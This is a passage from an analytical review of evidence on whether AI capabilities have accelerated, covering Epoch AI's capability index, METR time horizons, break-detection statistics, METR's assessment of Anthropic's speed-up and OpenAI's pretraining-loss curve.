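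The newer slope can also be tested on models released after Epoch AI estimated it. In the September 2026 version of the index, the record rose 9.4 points, from 153.1 (Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025) to 162.5 (Claude Fable 5, June 2026). Over that time, it would have risen 8.6 points at a rate of 15.5 points a year, or 4.6 points at a rate of 8.3. The actual gain is much closer to what the faster rate implies, although the comparison depends on two models, each with an interval of several points.

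### A test with planted speed-ups

Ho and colleagues also tested this kind of method on simulated data, where the right answer is known. They simulated AI models whose capabilities grew linearly and then sped up by a known factor, for example at the start of 2027. The difficulty of new benchmarks kept rising at the old rate. They scored each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and discarded scores close to 0 or 100%. They then estimated capabilities from the remaining scores and fitted a line with one bend to the frontier models. They counted a speed-up as detected if the later slope exceeded the earlier one by a set factor.

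With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the growth rate within two to three months when all new models sped up. Detection took about four times as long when the noise was raised from half the baseline to four times the baseline. The size of the speed-up had little effect on detection time.

They then ran the method on simulated data without any speed-up. It still reported a speed-up 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the period. A reported speed-up therefore multiplies the odds of a real one by at most 1/0.38, or about 2.6. The quick detection is also less impressive given this error rate, because a method that reports speed-ups this readily will often report one soon after a real break too. Ho and colleagues call the method ad hoc and recommend it only for flagging possible speed-ups to examine further.

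On the real data, it put the break in April 2024, with growth 1.95 times as fast afterwards. That was just below the threshold of 2, so it didn't formally count as a detection. The date agrees with Epoch AI's, but this isn't independent confirmation because both analyses use largely the same benchmark scores.

### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a more careful study of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each. Three use straight lines: a single line, a line with at most one break, and independent lines for reasoning models and for the rest. The other five are smooth: a line with a logarithmic term, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential, and a hyperbola,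 which reaches infinity at a finite date.

They compared the curves by expanding-window cross-validation:

1. Fit each curve to the earliest part of the series only, for example the ECI up to June 2024.
2. Predict the later observations and record the errors.
3. Add one more observation to the fitted part and repeat until the data run out.

The main score was the root mean square error over the six months after each cut-off, a period the analysts had chosen beforehand. Curves with unnecessary parameters tend to do badly on this test because they fit noise and then miss the next points. The analysts also prepared the data in four ways, one of which filled in daily values between record-setting models so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress.

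Epoch AI found strong evidence of a speed-up on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best across the three. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML V2, however, a single straight line predicted best.

Cross-validation doesn't remove every advantage of hindsight. Epoch AI had already reported a bend in the ECI when it chose these curves, and dividing models into reasoning and non-reasoning is obvious only to someone who knows what happened in September 2024. The three measures also overlap, because the mathematics index and the ECI share several benchmarks, so together they provide weaker evidence than three independent measures would.

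In September 2026, Epoch AI updated the ECI trends and found that record-setting reasoning models had improved by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. Ten of the 13 reasoning models in that series are OpenAI's, so it is unclear how much of the break was specific to OpenAI.

These two lines help explain why segmented regression put the break in April, five months before the first reasoning models. The line for reasoning models, extended backwards, meets the other line in early February 2024. Segmented regression fits connected lines, which cannot jump, so the steeper segment has to start early to reach the later points. A jump in September can therefore appear as a change in slope in the spring, so the estimated date does not reliably indicate the cause.

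The figure of 6 points a year is also uncertain, because the best non-reasoning score rose unevenly. It barely moved between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, from 126.2 to 126.5 in almost a year, then rose 11 points to 137.6 with GPT-4.5 over the following year. Either GPT-4 was unusually far ahead of its time, or non-reasoning models sped up as well, in which case reasoning is not the whole explanation. Epoch AI warned in its April report that the division between reasoning and non-reasoning models isn't clean, because developers also began to use more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer at around the same time.

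### Similar fits, different forecasts

Several of the smooth curves predicted almost as well as the two lines. Epoch AI tested this by removing one observation, or a tenth of the daily values, at a time and checking whether a different curve then predicted best. For each individual measure, several accelerating curves could still be the best, so Epoch AI could not identify a single growth rate.

A bent line and a quadratic are hard to tell apart over a few years of data. Suppose a trend grows by 8.3 points a year for two years and by 15.5 points a year for the next two. The best-fitting quadratic is never more than 1.3 points away from this bent line. The real ECI values scatter around Epoch AI's bent line by about 2.9 points, so 17 values are hardly enough to distinguish the two curves. The curves diverge after the data end because the quadratic keeps getting steeper. It is 6 points above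 the bent line after one year and 25 points above it after three, a larger gap than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

For the time horizon too, rejecting a constant growth rate is much easier than choosing an alternative. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four curves to METR's data and found that they described the past about equally well but disagreed strongly about the future.

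METR's estimates of time-horizon growth have risen. Its first dataset, from March 2025, showed time horizons doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR noted then that growth might have sped up in 2024, but according to *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, only six data points supported this. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase per year. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* had predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of compute spending, but METR's latest figure shows no sign of a slowdown yet.

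The older and newer rates come from different sets of tasks. In METR's January revision, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the trend was somewhat sensitive to which tasks were included, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) also describes a correction that lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. The uncorrected error could have made growth appear to speed up, but only slightly, because a 20% cut removes about a third of a doubling, while a horizon that doubles every four months doubles six times in two years.

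### Could the scale itself create the bend?

Unlike computing power, AI capability has no physical unit. The distance between two scores on a capability scale depends on how the scale was built, so steady improvement will look like a burst wherever the scale gives more points for the same improvement.

Nguyen and Fithian found a stretch of this kind in METR's tasks. METR assumes that difficulty for an AI model rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. When Nguyen and Fithian instead let the data determine the shape, difficulty stayed nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. A model that improved steadily should move quickly through this range and then appear to slow down.

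The record horizons instead grew faster after the frontier had left the flat stretch. In the METR figures that Epoch AI used, the frontier was inside that stretch from GPT-4 in March 2023 (5 minutes) to the second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024 (30 minutes), and the horizon doubled every 8 months or slightly less. From there to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 (289 minutes), it doubled every 4 months. The estimate for Opus 4.5 is very uncertain, but ending the series with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (162 minutes), released a few days earlier, still gives a doubling time of just over 5 months.

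Another result from Nguyen and Fithian explains why the expected burst is missing. Their model estimates each AI system's ability from its results on all the tasks, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these abilities were almost identical to METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996). Because METR's method draws a straight line through the flat stretch, its horizons behave like an ability score, and the local distortion mostly disappears. The flat stretch therefore does not account for the speed-up, though it is a good reason not to take a horizon of 10 minutes literally.

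A distortion that affects both measures would be harder to detect. The ECI and the time horizon agree closely, and Ho and colleagues could predict the logarithm of the time horizon from their capability scores with an R² of 0.85. This agreement is less reassuring than it would be if the measures were independent, because both rely heavily on tasks that a computer can mark, especially in programming and mathematics. Developers can use such tasks for reinforcement learning. If they began to train models for this kind of work in 2024, both measures would speed up at about the same time, even if other abilities kept improving at the old rate. Researchers also tend to design new benchmarks around the strengths and weaknesses of current models, which could distort both measures in similar ways.

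The result for WeirdML V2 fits this explanation. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no external tools, and Epoch AI notes that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on this setting. *WeirdML Time Horizons* likewise reports that a single curve fits the horizons on this benchmark well from June 2023 to February 2026, although language models estimated how long the tasks would take a human.

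But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. If models come out at a constant rate, halving the length of this early period makes the standard error of its slope 2.8 times as large, so a test on this benchmark could easily miss a speed-up like the one in the ECI. If progress on WeirdML V2 really did not speed up, the other results could still be true, but they would show a speed-up on the kinds of programming and mathematics problems that developers were training for rather than in AI capabilities as a whole.

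## Signs of a further speed-up in company data, 2025 and 2026

Two recent reports of a speed-up rest on data from inside AI companies. Anthropic's models seem to have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and OpenAI's base models have improved at text prediction at about seven times their earlier rate since February 2026. Both breaks are near the end of their data series, where a break is hardest to establish.

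### Testing the end of a series

A slope fitted to the few observations after a recent break is very uncertain. Suppose developers release about six models a year and scores scatter around the trend by 2.9 points, as they do on the ECI. The standard error of the new slope is then about 8 points a year after six months (three models), 3.5 after one year (six models) and 1.3 after two years (twelve models). The ECI's growth rate rose by about 7 points a year in 2024. Even if the old slope were known exactly, a change of that size could not be distinguished from noise after six months and would be only about two standard errors from zero after a year.

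Trimming also adds a delay. A sup-F test usually excludes break dates in the first and last 15% of the sample, so in four years of data it cannot place a break in about the last seven months.

Andrews, who worked out the critical values for the sup-F test, proposed a different approach in *End-of-Sample Instability Tests* (2003). It needs only a few observations after a suspected break, provided that the analyst knows the date. A simplified version works like this:

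1. Fit the trend to the n observations before the date.
2. Extend it over the last m observations and add up the squared errors.
3. Calculate the same sum for every block of m consecutive observations before the date, each time leaving part of the block out of the fit.
4. The p-value is the share of those blocks with a sum at least as large as the one at the end.

The earlier blocks show how badly the trend usually misses m points in a row, so the errors need not be normal or independent, as long as they behave the same way throughout the series. The comparison is rough for a line fitted against time, because predicting beyond the end of a line is harder than filling a gap in the middle. A result at the 5% level takes about 20 blocks. A series with n earlier points gives n − m + 1 blocks, and few series of AI models are long enough.

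Another option is to update the probability of a break with every new observation. Ryan Adams and David MacKay published the best-known method, Bayesian online changepoint detection, in 2007. It tracks the run length r, the number of observations since the last break. When a new observation x arrives, each possible run either continues or ends:

weight(r + 1) = old weight(r) × p(x | r) × (1 − H)

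weight(0) = the sum over r of old weight(r) × p(x | r) × H

Here p(x | r) is the probability of x given the data in the current run, and H, which the analyst sets in advance, is the chance of a break at any one observation. Dividing the weights by their total turns them into probabilities.

If H is 1/20 and each observation after a break is twice as likely under the new trend as under the old, a break at a given date becomes more likely than not after five observations and more than 95% likely after nine. The method needs no trimming, but with so few data points the result depends heavily on H and on the slopes the analyst considers plausible beforehand. The standard version also assumes independent errors, so it can falsely detect a new trend when there is a run of strong models.

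### Anthropic's models since October 2025

The most detailed evidence on a single company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, which includes unreleased models. Bot Mutiny gives these ratios of growth since October 2025 to growth before it:

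| Analysis | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times would not have been surprising.

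*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), on LessWrong, discusses a version of METR's chart in which the new trend is about 29 points a year. Dividing by the speed-up ratio of 1.9 gives an earlier rate of about 15 points a year. A year of data follows the break, so the break is well inside the range that a trimmed search would cover. The main interval for the ratio excludes 1, the value that would mean no speed-up, but some reasonable analysis choices almost eliminate the speed-up. The interval would also be too narrow if October 2025 was picked from the chart but treated as a date fixed in advance.

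METR offered two explanations for the lower ratio of 1.4. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the measured speed-up would be an error in the baseline.

Outsiders cannot assess most of the remaining evidence. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. According to the report, as quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR had also seen internal metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning and forecasts for a future model.

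The exact ratio matters because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes its two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and the speed-up must plausibly come from AI automating that research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs. Anthropic said in its prospectus for a stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed it.

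The AECI data cannot settle this. Taken at face value, METR's interval implies a roughly 40% chance that the true ratio is above 2. The policy also compares current progress with the fastest sustained earlier rate, which could be higher than the average from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic faced the same difficulty in August 2026, when it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. In the private version of that report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated that one of the indicators in the report implied a factor of 1.97.

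### A jump or a new slope

Including the unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz notes that, based on public models alone, one could argue that scores jumped with Claude Mythos, the first of a family of Anthropic models larger than its Opus models, and otherwise kept rising at the old rate. The unreleased models make that argument hard to maintain because they continue the steeper trend.

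The data could still reflect both a jump and a faster trend, since dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fitted quite well. Two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, which is about three weeks of progress at the new rate. dprkay took them to be versions of the same pretrained models as the public ones. If so, they add little independent evidence.

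Growth of 29 points a year instead of 15 puts Anthropic's models 14 points above the old trend after one year. If the cause was a one-off jump, the gap stays at 14 points, but if the slope changed, it grows to 28 points after two years and 42 after three.

### One speed-up per company

A break in one company's series does not mean that the whole field has sped up again. Responding to METR's report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist (2024) argued that the 2024 break in the ECI was really a speed-up at OpenAI. OpenAI's models then led for a while, so the frontier trend nearly matched OpenAI's own. Anthropic's models showed no speed-up in 2024, but their growth rate doubled in late 2025, which is visible even in the ordinary ECI, and Anthropic then took the lead. On this account, each company's growth rate roughly doubled once, and the frontier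 is not growing at four times its original rate.

The argument points to a general problem with frontier series, which can speed up even when no company does. A frontier series follows whichever company is ahead, so it is the maximum of several lines, and the maximum of straight lines can only bend upwards. Suppose company A starts at 100 points and gains 10 a year, while company B starts at 90 and gains 15. The frontier grows by 10 points a year until B catches up after two years, and by 15 from then on, although neither company changed pace. Changes of leader are common. In Epoch AI's data, the record for non-reasoning models passed from OpenAI to Anthropic, Google, Anthropic, Google and back to OpenAI between May 2024 and February 2025.

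Adding companies together has a similar effect. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd looked at the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. It grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold. If one company grows 3.5-fold a year and another 10-fold, their total revenue grows about 4.2-fold when the faster company has a tenth of it and 6.8-fold when it has half, even though neither company has sped up.

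METR's main estimate uses only Anthropic's models, so pooling cannot explain the ratio of 1.9. nostalgebraist instead proposed that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning caused both OpenAI's break and Anthropic's, but reached Anthropic later. That would explain why the two speed-ups were similar in size, and it would make Anthropic's speed-up weak evidence that another will follow.

This explanation has two problems. First, Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before the break, so the delay would have to be in scaling up the training rather than in adopting the method. Second, Anthropic's models were already improving quickly before it had any reasoning models. Their best ECI score rose from 126.5 to 134.3 between Claude 3 Opus and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or about 12 points a year. Record-setting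 reasoning models, most of them OpenAI's, later improved by 14 points a year. If AECI points are about the same size as ECI points, catching up with OpenAI's methods would not explain a rate of 29 points a year. However, the 12-point figure comes from only a few uncertain scores, and the two scales may differ.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Bot Mutiny reports that METR guessed AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons, according to Cotra, so others have to work from indirect evidence.

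Part of that evidence comes from ruling out other explanations. Davidson (2026) points out in *Updates from METR report* that growth in Anthropic's training compute did not speed up, so training compute is unlikely to explain a change in slope. Hiring and the compute available for experiments could also explain it. METR also thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025, but Anthropic redacted the details.

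Cotra calculated how much AI would have to help. Capabilities grow through additional training compute and through better algorithms. If each normally contributes half, and compute keeps growing at the old rate, algorithmic progress must triple for the total to double. Algorithmic progress in turn depends on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments. If the two matter equally,

algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

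so tripling it with labour alone takes nine times as much labour. Cotra arrived at a range of 4 to 9 times, and suggested that the figure might now be about 10 because the easiest improvements come first. Anthropic staff informally reported an uplift of about 12 times from internal models.

The attribution to AI is sensitive to the size of the estimated uplift. Under the same formula, doubling labour multiplies algorithmic progress by only 1.4 and total progress by 1.2. METR researcher Kwa (2026) estimated an uplift of more than 2 from coding agents alone, using Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Others at METR disagreed with the assumptions. An uplift of just over 2 could explain only a small part of a doubled pace, so the claim that AI accounts for most of it depends on a figure closer to the one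 staff reported, and self-reports are weak evidence.

The timing makes AI assistance a more plausible cause of the later progress than of the original break. Models released in October 2025 came from research done in the preceding months, when coding agents were less capable. Anthropic also attributed Mythos's leap in capabilities to human efforts. AI could still be sustaining a faster pace that began for other reasons, which is close to METR's view.

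### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI's data measure something narrower than the AECI. Log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, is a base model's average error in predicting the next token (a word or part of a word):

L = −(1/N) × the sum of ln p(each token, given the text before it)

Lower is better. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, as Kaplan notes, so the introduction of reasoning models should not bend it.

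METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) uses the loss figures OpenAI published for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all of which OpenAI measured on the same held-out text from its own codebase. In the best fit of two connected lines, loss falls by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio ranges from about 4 to 10 depending on how the analyst fits the trend, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on the Swedish news site Techkoll.

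At least four of the models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.2) came out before the break, which leaves at most nine after it, all within about nine months. Andrews's end-of-sample test cannot give a result at the 5% level because there are too few earlier models to form 20 blocks. The change is still large, since nine months at the new rate lower the loss by about 0.12, more than it fell between 2022 and early 2026. The fit excludes an unreleased OpenAI model with an even lower loss, so the improvement did not end with the last released model.

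The first line is flat, and some of the second line's steep decline is a return to a loss that OpenAI had already reached. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4 from almost three years earlier, and that GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5, an unusually large model released in February 2025. OpenAI's main series therefore did not match GPT-4.5's loss until 2026. In a frontier series, which would keep only record-low losses, the rapid progress would start later.

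This supports the explanation that gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, called the null hypothesis to beat. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have combined the delayed improvements with computing power it had been unable to use effectively. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would have been long enough for another large training run, which outside estimates put at three to four months. If this explanation is right, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog of improvements.

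AI-assisted research could produce the same curve. Both explanations could be true, because AI could have helped OpenAI solve its pretraining problems. The loss series alone cannot distinguish them, because both predict a steep fall in 2026 and differ mainly in what they predict afterwards.

Measurement problems are less likely to explain the whole break. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had little held-out data. Mowshowitz doubted that this was the cause. Every model was tested on the same text, so an unusually easy or hard sample would affect all of them. However, training newer models on more code could lower their loss on a codebase without improving them equally elsewhere.

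A change of tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, could also distort the series. OpenAI adopted a new one with GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the figures correct for that. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model predicts the same text equally well overall. If the loss was 0.6 and the new tokenizer produces 5% fewer tokens, the loss per token would rise by about 0.03, enough to hide more than a year of progress at the old rate. Correcting for this would reduce the ratio from about seven to between four and five. But the switch happened in 2024, so it could make the first line too flat but would not explain the drop in 2026.

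### Why capability scores show no matching break

Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December 2026. According to METR's comparison, as summarised by Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also appears to have fallen faster in 2026, but the speed-up is less clear than OpenAI's. One reason may be that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was relatively flat. One would expect this difference if much of OpenAI's break was a recovery from a stalled period. The companies used different text, so the levels and slopes of their curves are not directly comparable.

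Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index has a break at the date corresponding to the sevenfold change in loss's rate of decline. Such a break might be expected if lower loss makes models more capable. In a research note of 5 December, METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, such as those spent on reasoning. According to Techkoll, they hypothesize that progress in this ability can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly changes, and that the balance between improving this ability and lowering loss has varied across OpenAI's models. METR describes such notes as unfinished work that gets less review than its reports.

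Kaplan's account of Anthropic's models fits the first half of this explanation. Large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised their ECI scores but barely changed their loss. OpenAI's scores could likewise have risen through better reasoning from 2024 to 2025, while pretraining stood still. The second half requires more of a coincidence, because the ECI could only continue on a straight line in 2026 if gains from reasoning slowed by about as much as gains from pretraining increased. That could happen if OpenAI moved researchers and compute from reasoning to pretraining, but the loss and benchmark data do not show whether it did.
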